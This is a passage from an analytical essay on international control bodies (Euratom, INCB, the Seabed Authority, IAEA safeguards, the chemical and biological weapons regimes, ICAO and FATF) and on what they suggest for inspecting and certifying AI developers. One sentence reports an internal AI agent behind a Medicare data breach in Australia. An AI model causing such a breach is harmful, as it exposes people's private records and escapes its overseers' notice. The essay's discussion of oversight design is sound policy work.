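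Euratom's strongest sanctions don't depend on who owns the nuclear material. If a company breaks the safeguards rules, the Commission can warn it, put it under outside administration for up to four months or withdraw its nuclear material. The Commission can withdraw natural uranium on the same terms as enriched uranium, although the Community owns only the enriched kind. In 1990 the Commission imposed an administrator on a fuel factory at Lingen in West Germany, which had mistakenly shipped enriched uranium to the United States.

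### Morphine by annual estimate

The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) has thirteen members, who serve as individual experts under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. Nearly every state has joined the Convention, which limits narcotics to medical and scientific use and requires each government to estimate its country's needs for the coming year. The Board owns no drugs, but according to INCB's *Narcotic Drugs* (2024), these estimates have legal value once the Board confirms them, and their totals set the maximum that a state may import and manufacture.

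Morphine is a good example, because factories convert much of it into codeine. Suppose a country is planning for 2027. By 30 June 2026 its health ministry tells the Board that patients will need 100 kilograms, that a factory will convert another 400 kilograms into codeine, and that stocks should rise from 50 to 70 kilograms. The Board compares the figures with those of earlier years, asks about anything odd and publishes the confirmed estimate before the new year. If the country exports no morphine, the most it may manufacture and import in 2027 is

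100 + 400 + (70 − 50) = 520 kilograms.

If its own factories make 300 kilograms of morphine, it may import up to 220. Each shipment needs an import permit from the buyer's government and an export permit from the seller's. The seller's government must also check that the order is within the buyer's estimate. Governments can now exchange these permits electronically, according to United Nations in Ukraine. They also report their trade to the Board every quarter.

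If an epidemic raises demand in the middle of the year, the country can file a supplementary estimate. If it exceeds its limit without filing one, the Board can notify the other parties. They must then stop exporting morphine to that country for the rest of the year, except where an exporting government considers a shipment essential for treating the sick. The full accounts for 2027 are not due until the middle of 2028, so the Board gets complete figures late. Its published volume of requirements for 2024 had statistics only for 2022.

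The weak point is the original estimate. A 1972 amendment lets the Board publish its own figure when it disagrees with a government, but the Board has no right to send inspectors into a country without that country's consent. For serious breaches of the Convention as a whole, it can only recommend that other states stop trading drugs with the offender. The system seems to have done little to slow the boom in American opioid prescriptions in the 2000s, because those drugs counted as medical need at the time.

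The limits bind only the legal trade, because drug traffickers do not file estimates. INCB also monitors chemicals used to make drugs illegally. In March 2025, according to the United Nations in Ukraine, one of its notification systems helped stop three tons of a chemical that could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. A similar system of national estimates for AI would require agreement on how much compute a country legitimately needs, whereas estimates for morphine can be based, at least roughly, on medical need.

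### Mining rights on the deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, resembles the Atomic Development Authority more than the other three bodies do. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of humankind, and no state may claim any part of it. The International Seabed Authority is meant to control all mining there and has an operating arm, the Enterprise, that could mine on behalf of everyone. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 172 member states, plus the European Union, Niue, the Cook Islands and Palestine.

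A company needs a member state's sponsorship and a contract with the Authority, and the contract gives it exclusive rights to explore an area. The Authority can fine a contractor, or suspend or end its contract after serious violations, but the contractor can usually go to court before the penalty takes effect. A Council of 36 states makes most of the decisions.

The United States and other industrial countries rejected much of the original design. An agreement adopted in July 1994, a few months before the Convention entered into force, removed the parts they disliked most.

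| Convention of 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|
| Companies had to offer their mining technology to the Enterprise | The Enterprise has to get technology on the open market or through joint ventures |
| The Authority limited production, to protect mines on land | No production ceiling |
| States had to help fund the first mine of the Enterprise | No duty to fund it, and the Enterprise must start with joint ventures |
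| A later conference could change the mining rules for every member once three quarters had ratified | No such conference |
| The Council decided by majorities that varied with the subject | Where consensus fails, certain groups of states can block a decision |

One of these groups consists of four large consumers or importers of the minerals, so three states can block a decision that the other 33 support. The Council also cannot easily refuse an application to explore or mine once its technical commission recommends approval, because rejection takes a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every group. In 1994 the Authority kept its exclusive legal control over mining but lost much of its power to limit production or to mine on its own account.

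The agreement also offered a permanent Council seat to the United States, as the largest economy. The United States signed it, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention, so the country is not a member of the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for mining in both international and American waters. The legal basis is the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. According to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), the act was meant to be an interim framework while the Convention was being negotiated. The American government treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, has said that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

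The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is seeking seabed minerals through both the Authority and the United States. One subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), holds a contract with the Authority to explore part of the Pacific. Another applied to the American ocean agency, NOAA, in January 2026 for the right to explore and mine 65,000 square kilometres, which partly overlap with areas the group holds under contracts with the Authority. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports that NOAA found this application fully compliant on 28 April and certified a second one in May, for exploration of another 122,000 square kilometres. Despite the headline, certification only allowed the environmental review to start. Conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting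 of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency had not made the relevant documents public. Three other companies have also applied for exploration licences.

On 9 November 2026 The Metals Company was still waiting for permission to mine. It expected NOAA's decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). That date may be optimistic, or may refer to an earlier step, because Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* says a draft environmental statement, public comment and a final statement must all follow certification. In *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, the industry writer van Dyke reports that a senior NOAA official promised the first certification for commercial mining within two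 months and the first permit within twelve. The American government sold mining leases near American Samoa in November, but those areas are in American waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) adds that commercial deep-sea mining has not begun anywhere.

The Authority opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether the company's subsidiaries were breaking their contracts. NORI and a sister company sued the Authority in June 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls the case the first contentious proceedings before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July the judges let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to respect due process. The Metals Company's own account, *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International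 Tribunal* (2026), says this includes giving the subsidiaries enough information to respond meaningfully.

Days later the Council extended NORI's contract for five years. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority had found NORI met all the criteria for renewal. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, many Council members regarded the inquiry as a separate matter. That is a defensible reading of the rules, but the extension left NORI with exclusive rights from the Authority while its sister firm sought permission from a rival government for many of the same areas. The Authority has been working on its rules for commercial mining since 2014, and negotiations will resume only in March 2027, so even a company that wanted to mine under those rules would have to wait for the Authority to finish them.

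### Where control was real

| | Members | Trust among them | Visibility of the goods | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Authority | 6 at first | Limited after the war, but with a common court | High | High: loss of the common market |
| Euratom | 6 at first, 27 now | Fairly high | High at civilian plants | Moderate: new safeguards and supply agreements |
| INCB | Nearly all states | Little needed for legal trade | High in legal trade, low outside it | Moderate, because exporters still apply the limits |
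| Seabed Authority | 172 states and 4 others | Low over mining and its profits | High | Low for a state that can license its own companies |

The two European bodies had the most direct power over companies and the fewest members. Their members had a court that could settle disputes and a wider bargain that each wanted to keep. These probably mattered more than trust, since the founders of the Coal and Steel Community had been at war seven years before it opened. Even with the court and the bargain, the members would not let the High Authority ration coal in 1959.

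How easily an activity can be detected explains less than one might expect about whether limits on it are applied. Detection is not the International Seabed Authority's difficulty, since a mining ship has to stay over its site for long periods and The Metals Company has published its plans. Morphine is much easier to hide, yet governments routinely apply the limits on it because legal trade requires permits from both the exporting and importing countries.

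The consequences of leaving seem to matter more. A country that leaves the Single Convention still has to buy medicines from countries that apply the Board's estimates. Bolivia left in 2012 to protect the traditional use of coca leaf and rejoined a year later, with an exception for that use. The United States never joined the Seabed Authority, and so far the main consequence has been that it has no vote there. The consequences could become more serious if members refused to buy seabed metals from it, but nobody has yet mined any to sell.

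None of the four bodies has combined exclusive title with full control over use. Euratom's title to fissile material is nominal. Its Supply Agency does have an exclusive right over contracts, but that right seldom restricts anyone. The Seabed Authority's exclusive control binds companies that depend on member states, but the United States disputes that it applies to American companies. The High Authority and the INCB had no title, but their limits still bound companies and governments. If a treaty gave an international body title to the world's AI chips but left companies an unlimited right to use them, inspectors would still have to find out what each large training run was for.

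## Inspection without ownership

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants that states and companies own and run, a method that the consultants of 1946 thought too weak by itself. Most countries accepted these inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which all members except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

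### From declaration to the Security Council

The process begins with a declaration. The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which a government reports all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities and describes each plant. It must report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so they leave out mines, where the 1946 plan would have begun. States that have also signed an additional protocol must supply information about their mines.

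The plant's own staff do most of the measuring. They divide the plant into areas, record what enters and leaves each one, and take stock at intervals. The government sends these accounts to the IAEA. The accounts for a power reactor should balance exactly, because the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that are easy to count. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, the accounts never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error.

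Inspectors then compare the records with the material. They weigh containers, take samples for the Agency's laboratories in Austria and measure radiation. Spent fuel in a storage pond gives off a blue glow, which inspectors can use to tell real fuel from dummies. They rely on seals and cameras between visits.

IAEA inspectors base the amount of material they look for on the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This figure allows for material lost in manufacture. The frequency of inspections depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

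| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

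The timeliness goals come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary and applied unless the Agency had concluded that a state had no undeclared material. The IAEA now writes a separate plan for each state. The one-month goal was always a compromise, because a state that had prepared everything else could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts between two visits.

If the figures do not fit, the inspectors look for an innocent explanation. They treat an unexplained difference of one significant quantity or more, or a refusal to let them in, as a possible anomaly. Serious cases go to the 35-state Board of Governors, which votes on whether the country is in non-compliance. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, requires that the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the Board still has considerable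 discretion over which violations to report and how long to wait. The Security Council can then impose sanctions if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member vetoes them. The permanent members are the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

Those five also face much lighter inspection. Each offers the IAEA a list of plants, the Agency selects some of them, and the state can later withdraw the material as its agreement allows. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's conclusion that, in that year, material in the five states' selected plants had remained in peaceful use or left safeguards under the agreed rules. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept inspection only of specified items. Other states may also take material out of safeguards for some military uses, such as fuelling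 a submarine, once they have made an arrangement with the IAEA.

### What the accounts can detect

For each area of a plant, inspectors and operators calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Consider a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. It starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and has 140 kg left. The material unaccounted for is

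100 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 140 = 10 kg.

A gap of 10 kg is more than enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure, but the material may not be missing, because the gap is well within the expected error. The Agency expects a standard error of 1% when a plant of this type closes its balance, and 1% of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Eighty kilograms is only one standard deviation, so a state could hide more than that. The IAEA usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. If errors follow the normal distribution, a 5% chance puts the alarm threshold at about 1.64 standard deviations, or 132 kg. The actual loss would have to be about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities, to have a 90% chance of setting off the alarm, which the Agency classes as high.

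More frequent accounts would give inspectors a much better chance of noticing a large theft. If the plant closed its balance every month, with the same percentage error, the uncertainty for each month would fall to about 7 kg. A state could still hide the theft of a kilogram or two at a time, because a badly calibrated instrument tends to repeat its error every month. Other plants are easier to check, because the expected error is 0.2% at an enrichment plant and 0.5% at one that makes plutonium fuel.

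Japan built a reprocessing plant of about this size at Rokkasho. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002) gave its capacity as up to 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and claimed that the IAEA would be unable to detect the theft of tens of kilograms. The arithmetic supports this claim for accounting alone, but the seals and cameras provide a separate check. The plant was still not in commercial operation twenty years after its planned start in 2005.

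*Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (Lyman 1998) describes an earlier problem at a smaller Japanese plant, where about 70 kg of plutonium became stuck inside the equipment and inspectors could not easily verify it. The operators spent several years and 100 million dollars reducing this to less than 10 kg. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* argues that the IAEA should not neglect this basic accounting at declared plants in favour of newer methods that assess a country as a whole. Those methods were a response to Iraq, where the declared accounts had been almost irrelevant.

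### Powers that the IAEA has not used

The Statute gives the IAEA some powers that would take it much closer to ownership. Under Article XII (reprinted in English in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974)), the Agency may approve how a country reprocesses spent fuel. It may also "require deposit with the Agency of any excess" of the recovered plutonium beyond what the country needs for research or its reactors. The country could later ask for the plutonium back for those purposes. The aim was to stop governments from stockpiling it.

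The IAEA has never required such a deposit. A group of government experts tried from 1978 to 1982 to design an international plutonium store but could not agree on how it would release material. Under Article XII, the power applies only to the Agency's own projects and to arrangements for which states request safeguards, and only as far as it is relevant to them. The standard NPT agreement does not include it. When President Eisenhower proposed the Agency in 1953, he imagined that the nuclear powers would hand over some of their stocks, but they contributed very little. The IAEA does own a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which opened in 2019 for countries that cannot buy fuel elsewhere.

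The Agency can also impose penalties itself. The Board can cut off technical aid and ask for equipment back. Under Article XIX of the Agency's statute, as printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR, members can suspend a state that persistently breaks its agreements, by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation. They do not seem to have suspended any state on this ground. The Board did stop most aid to North Korea in 1994, and North Korea left the Agency within days. An inspectorate that depends on consent has reason to be careful with penalties, since the offender may respond by ending the remaining inspections.

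Comprehensive agreements also allow special inspections of places a state has not declared. The IAEA carried one out in Romania in 1992, at the new government's invitation. It demanded another in North Korea in 1993 and has not demanded one since.

### Iraq and North Korea

In the 1980s inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access. They uncovered a large programme to enrich uranium for a bomb, including work in buildings at Tuwaitha that the routine inspections had not covered. The earlier inspectors had done roughly what their rules required, which was to check the material Iraq declared, but Iraq had mostly used undeclared material for the programme.

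Safeguards may still have made some difference. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash programme to make a single bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors. The fuel was under inspection, and Iraq planned to take it between two visits. The war stopped the work, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. The plan shows why the timeliness goals matter, but also that they may do little to deter a government willing to be caught a few months later.

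The IAEA's 2022 glossary traces the additional protocol, adopted in 1997, to the discovery of undeclared material and activities. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) likewise treat safeguards before 1991 as a separate stage.

Inspectors did better at detecting deception in North Korea. After its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The chemistry of the inspectors' samples did not match that account and suggested several rounds of reprocessing. The IAEA asked to examine two sites that it suspected of holding waste from the reprocessing, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's Board demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and in March North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The Board reported the country to the Security Council in April.

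The Council asked North Korea to cooperate and imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and a deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994, with inspectors watching the closed plants. The freeze lasted until North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. It tested a bomb in October 2006. Thirteen years earlier, a few grams of evidence had been enough to expose the false declaration, but nobody used the warning to recover the plutonium. Negotiators who had something to offer secured the freeze, which probably delayed a larger arsenal.

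### What inspectors can do when Iran refuses entry

The IAEA had measured Iran's declared uranium closely. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, though Iran would have to enrich it further to make an ordinary weapon.

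The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*), because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites that the agency had been investigating since 2018. Israel launched its first air strikes on Iranian nuclear plants the next day. The United States soon joined the strikes, and both countries attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

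Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran* describes visits to several undamaged sites by November 2025, and inspectors saw the Bushehr power station in September 2026. They were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, one day after Iran declared it, but the attack prevented the visit. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

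The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times. On 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after the finding, it voted to do so by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, which appears to be a confusion with a later resolution telling Iran to account for its uranium. According to the same article, the previous referral, in 2006, led to a series of sanctions. The procedure was the same in 2026, but the permanent members no longer agreed. With Russia and China opposed, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

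By mid-November Iran and the IAEA still disagreed about inspections. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA proposed a gradual return to inspections and admitted that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. On 18 November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the Agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful and had been unable to track the uranium continuously for about eighteen months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

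Iran offers several reasons for refusing. Its ambassador to the IAEA called safe access "materially impossible" after the bombing, and its president said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Gharibabadi suspected that the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). In 1946, the Soviet Union had similarly worried that inspectors would show its enemies what to bomb. This worry is harder to dismiss after two rounds of strikes on inspected plants, but it does not explain why Iran left questions about the undeclared sites unanswered for years before anyone attacked.

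In such a case the IAEA can publish what it no longer knows, watch from outside and ask its members to act. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the Agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. Outside observation, presumably by satellite, works reasonably well for detecting construction but poorly for tracking a few hundred kilograms of uranium in containers. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site but cannot go and check. As Libnanews points out, this inability to verify does not prove that uranium has been diverted.

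The 1946 plan was designed to make violations impossible to explain away. Governments have argued for more than a year over Iran's reasons for refusing entry, even though a refusal seems hard to explain away, since inspectors do not have to prove what is inside. The IAEA's warning is useful if other states are prepared to act on it, but the Agency cannot make them act.

### Chemical and biological weapons

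The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is designed to make refusal harder. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits declared chemical plants and watched members destroy their declared stockpiles until the United States destroyed the last munitions in 2023. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours. An IAEA special inspection needs either the state's agreement or a decision by the Board that the matter is urgent, so the accused state's friends can obstruct it much more easily.

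The host must give access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Under what the Convention calls managed access, it may cover equipment, shut down computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. The delay and the restrictions give the host some opportunity to remove evidence, but they also let a company or an army admit inspectors without revealing everything it knows.

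No member has used its right to request a challenge inspection, perhaps because a member that made a false accusation would be embarrassed and might face a demand in return. Members have preferred less confrontational methods. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which the OPCW helped to remove, but the inspectorate failed to get a complete declaration. The OPCW also sent fact-finding teams, and later investigators, to examine reported attacks in Syria. The investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's vote.

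The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Members are supposed to exchange annual reports, but many do not submit them, and the support unit in Geneva has only a few staff. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to launch the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed infected meat. Other states had no right to visit the site, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin.

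Negotiators spent several years on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its companies and its defence research. The technical objection is serious. A laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and a small culture of bacteria can grow into a large one, so inspectors have no fixed stock to account for. But inspectors in Sverdlovsk could have examined patients and tissue samples, as American scientists eventually did, and the Soviet claim that contaminated meat caused the anthrax outbreak there would probably not have lasted thirteen years.

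### Inspectors inside AI laboratories

In July 2026 Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the United Nations Development Programme, argued for a similar presence in the laboratories that make frontier AI. He complains that the United Nations treats AI as something countries receive, addresses it through ethical principles and summits, and has no staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Accascina asks why the other 191 members of the United Nations should not have the same assurance.

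He gives a recent example of the dependence that worries him. The American government used export controls to suspend Anthropic's most capable model, and about two weeks later allowed roughly a hundred American institutions to use it. Other countries had no part in either decision.

Accascina proposes a small evaluation unit, assembled from existing United Nations bodies, that would invite developers to extend their agreements with the British and American governments to include it. Developers might accept because one internationally trusted test could spare them a different one in every country. He says the staff would examine models before release, training runs and incidents, but gives little further detail. The IAEA's procedure suggests a fuller list.

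| Step | In a nuclear plant | In an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Plant design and stocks of material | Large training runs, models in internal use, serious incidents |
| Measurement | Weighing and sampling | Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, with the model's safeguards switched off |
| Inspection | Visits, seals and cameras | Training records, logs of what agents have done, security of the weights, interviews with staff |
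| Finding | A significant quantity missing, or access refused | A dangerous ability above an agreed level, a false declaration, or access refused |

Inspections should cover internal use because tests before release can miss it. The agent behind the Medicare breach in Australia was internal, and an inspector with a right to see OpenAI's incident records could have known about the breach weeks before the Australian government did. Measurements would be harder to agree on for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA can disagree with a government about an explanation, but both measure material in the same units, whereas the result of an AI test depends on how skilfully the tester prompts the model and how much time the model gets.

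The main political difficulty, as Accascina acknowledges, is that most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, and neither shows much interest in admitting outsiders. He replies that Washington and Moscow looked just as unlikely to cooperate in 1953, but the IAEA existed four years later because they came to prefer that each could see what the other was doing. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the agency they created mostly inspects other countries, and both kept their own weapons plants closed to it. An AI inspectorate that copied this arrangement would have its weakest rights in the United States and China, where it was most needed.

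Accascina's unit would also differ from the IAEA by making its agreements with companies instead of with governments, which can order a plant to admit inspectors. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) argues that AI is shifting power from states to private firms, and notes that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models in a Stanford survey. Direct agreements with companies could therefore get inspectors in sooner than a treaty, but they would be easier to leave, and some developers might never sign.

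Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of international bodies including the IAEA, recommends asking which of these bodies' functions AI needs rather than which body to copy. Microsoft has an interest in the answer, but the advice is sensible here. The Chemical Weapons Convention's system of managed access may suit AI laboratories better than anything in the nuclear system. Inspectors could run tests on the developer's own computers and take away the results without holding the weights. The developer would have to let the inspectors choose the tests, and the inspectors would need a way to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use.

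A developer that turned away a voluntary unit would break no rule, so other countries could infer less from its refusal than they have from Iran's. Governments could make such a refusal illegal by requiring developers under national law to admit the unit's staff, without creating a world inspectorate. In the United States and China, this would still depend on the national governments, whose reluctance Accascina describes.

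## Standards enforced through access to markets

A government that will not admit foreign inspectors may still regulate its AI developers if they would otherwise lose customers abroad. Some international bodies already rely on this pressure. They write standards and audit states, and member states penalize a state that falls short by closing their markets to its companies.

### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago. It sets aviation standards, including those for pilots' licences, flight recorders and the carriage of lithium batteries. According to Microsoft's collection, a panel of technical experts who do not represent their governments drafts each standard, and a commission of 19 members reviews it. The Council of 36 states can then adopt it by a two-thirds majority.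 All member states have three months to object, and unless a majority of them do, the standard takes effect four months after its adoption.

A state that does not intend to follow part of an International Civil Aviation Organization standard can declare a "difference" to notify other states where its rules depart from the standard. Those states may then withhold approval from its airlines, which gives it a reason to comply eventually.

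ICAO's auditors examine a state's aviation laws and how well its authorities oversee the industry, but leave the inspection of airlines and airports to those authorities. ICAO publishes the results, including any serious safety concerns, but it cannot fine a state or ground an aircraft. ICAO's Assembly can suspend a state's vote if the Council finds the state in default.

The heavier penalty comes from national regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately audits other countries against ICAO's standards and rates each one Category 1 if it complies or Category 2 if it does not. In May 2021 it moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. The FAA gave Mexico technical help and restored its rating in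 September 2023. The European Union instead keeps a blacklist of unsafe airlines, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.

The standard is therefore international, but a country that closes its market to another decides for itself whether the other has broken the standard. ICAO has a procedure for settling disagreements, but states seldom pursue a dispute to a decision.

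The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a weakness in auditing the regulator instead of the product. The FAA, probably the most influential aviation regulator in the world, had approved the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day or so and the European Union followed, both before the United States. An audit of the American system had not prevented the mistake, but other countries could ban the aircraft from their airspace without permission from ICAO or the United States.

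### A blacklist without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has less legal authority than ICAO but may have more influence. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to coordinate their policies against money laundering, and later added terrorist financing to its remit. It has no founding treaty and only about forty members, yet about 200 economies have adopted its recommendations.

FATF's evaluators are experts from member countries, usually five to a team, who spend about ten working days in the country under review. They check whether it has the right laws and judge how well those laws work against eleven outcomes. All the members meet to settle the final report at least 27 weeks after the visit. FATF also publishes a grey list and a blacklist three times a year. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses and have promised to fix them. Countries on the blacklist have made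 too little progress or are not cooperating, and FATF calls on its members to apply extra checks and countermeasures to them.

Many banks update their country risk ratings when FATF publishes its grey list, although grey-listing does not legally restrict any transaction. Payments to a listed country may then need more checks, and some banks decide that serving customers there is no longer worth the extra work.

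*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates how FATF grey-listing affects the money entering a country, using quarterly data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been grey-listed at some point. Simply comparing listed and unlisted countries would mislead, because countries with weak controls may attract less money anyway, and banks may reduce their business there during the evaluation, months before the list appears.

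They therefore used two methods. In the first, they used machine learning to select, from a large set of economic variables, those that help predict a country's financial flows or its listing. They then measured how far inflows in the quarters around the listing departed from what these variables implied. In the second, they looked for an abrupt change in the quarter of publication, assuming that nothing else would change so suddenly at the same time.

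Inflows through banks and capital markets fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of 25 billion dollars, that is 325 to 650 million dollars. The abrupt change at publication was 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Outflows changed by a smaller amount and less consistently. When a country left the list, it recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, perhaps because banks that have closed a relationship are slow to reopen it. This weakens the incentive to comply, since a government that does everything FATF asks still does not recover the full loss.

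The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP, three to six times Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate, while some earlier studies found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui also measured only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have arrived as cryptocurrency or through informal transfers. They did not examine whether money laundering declined, so their results show that the lists put pressure on governments but not that FATF is asking for the right things.

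### Certifying states for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies the same approach to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than companies or models.

The founding states would first agree on minimum standards. Each would then write them into its own law and assign a national regulator to apply them. Trager and colleagues suggest that the standards could require three kinds of licence, and offer example thresholds.

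| Who or what needs a licence | Example threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model | More than 10^24 FLOP | Tell the regulator in advance about the training data, method and hardware; have the risks evaluated; control access after release |
| A company that trains such models | Above a set amount of compute | Show that its systems are secure and that it has kept the rules before |
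| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | Account for every chip bought; report customers who train frontier models; turn away unlicensed ones |

The IAIO would then check whether each state had passed the necessary laws and could enforce them, much as FATF does. A small state without the experts to supervise its own companies could ask the IAIO to monitor them on its behalf, but would still have to punish violations itself. Elsewhere the national regulator would deal with the companies, so a state with leading laboratories would not have to open them to foreign officials. But other countries would have to trust that regulator, as they had trusted the FAA.

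An uncertified state would lose customers, because certified states would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included its AI. If a company in a certified state built medical software on a model from an uncertified one, other certified states would have to refuse the software, so the company would have a reason to choose a different model. Certified states could also stop selling chips and models to uncertified states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes putting the ban on chip sales in a separate agreement.

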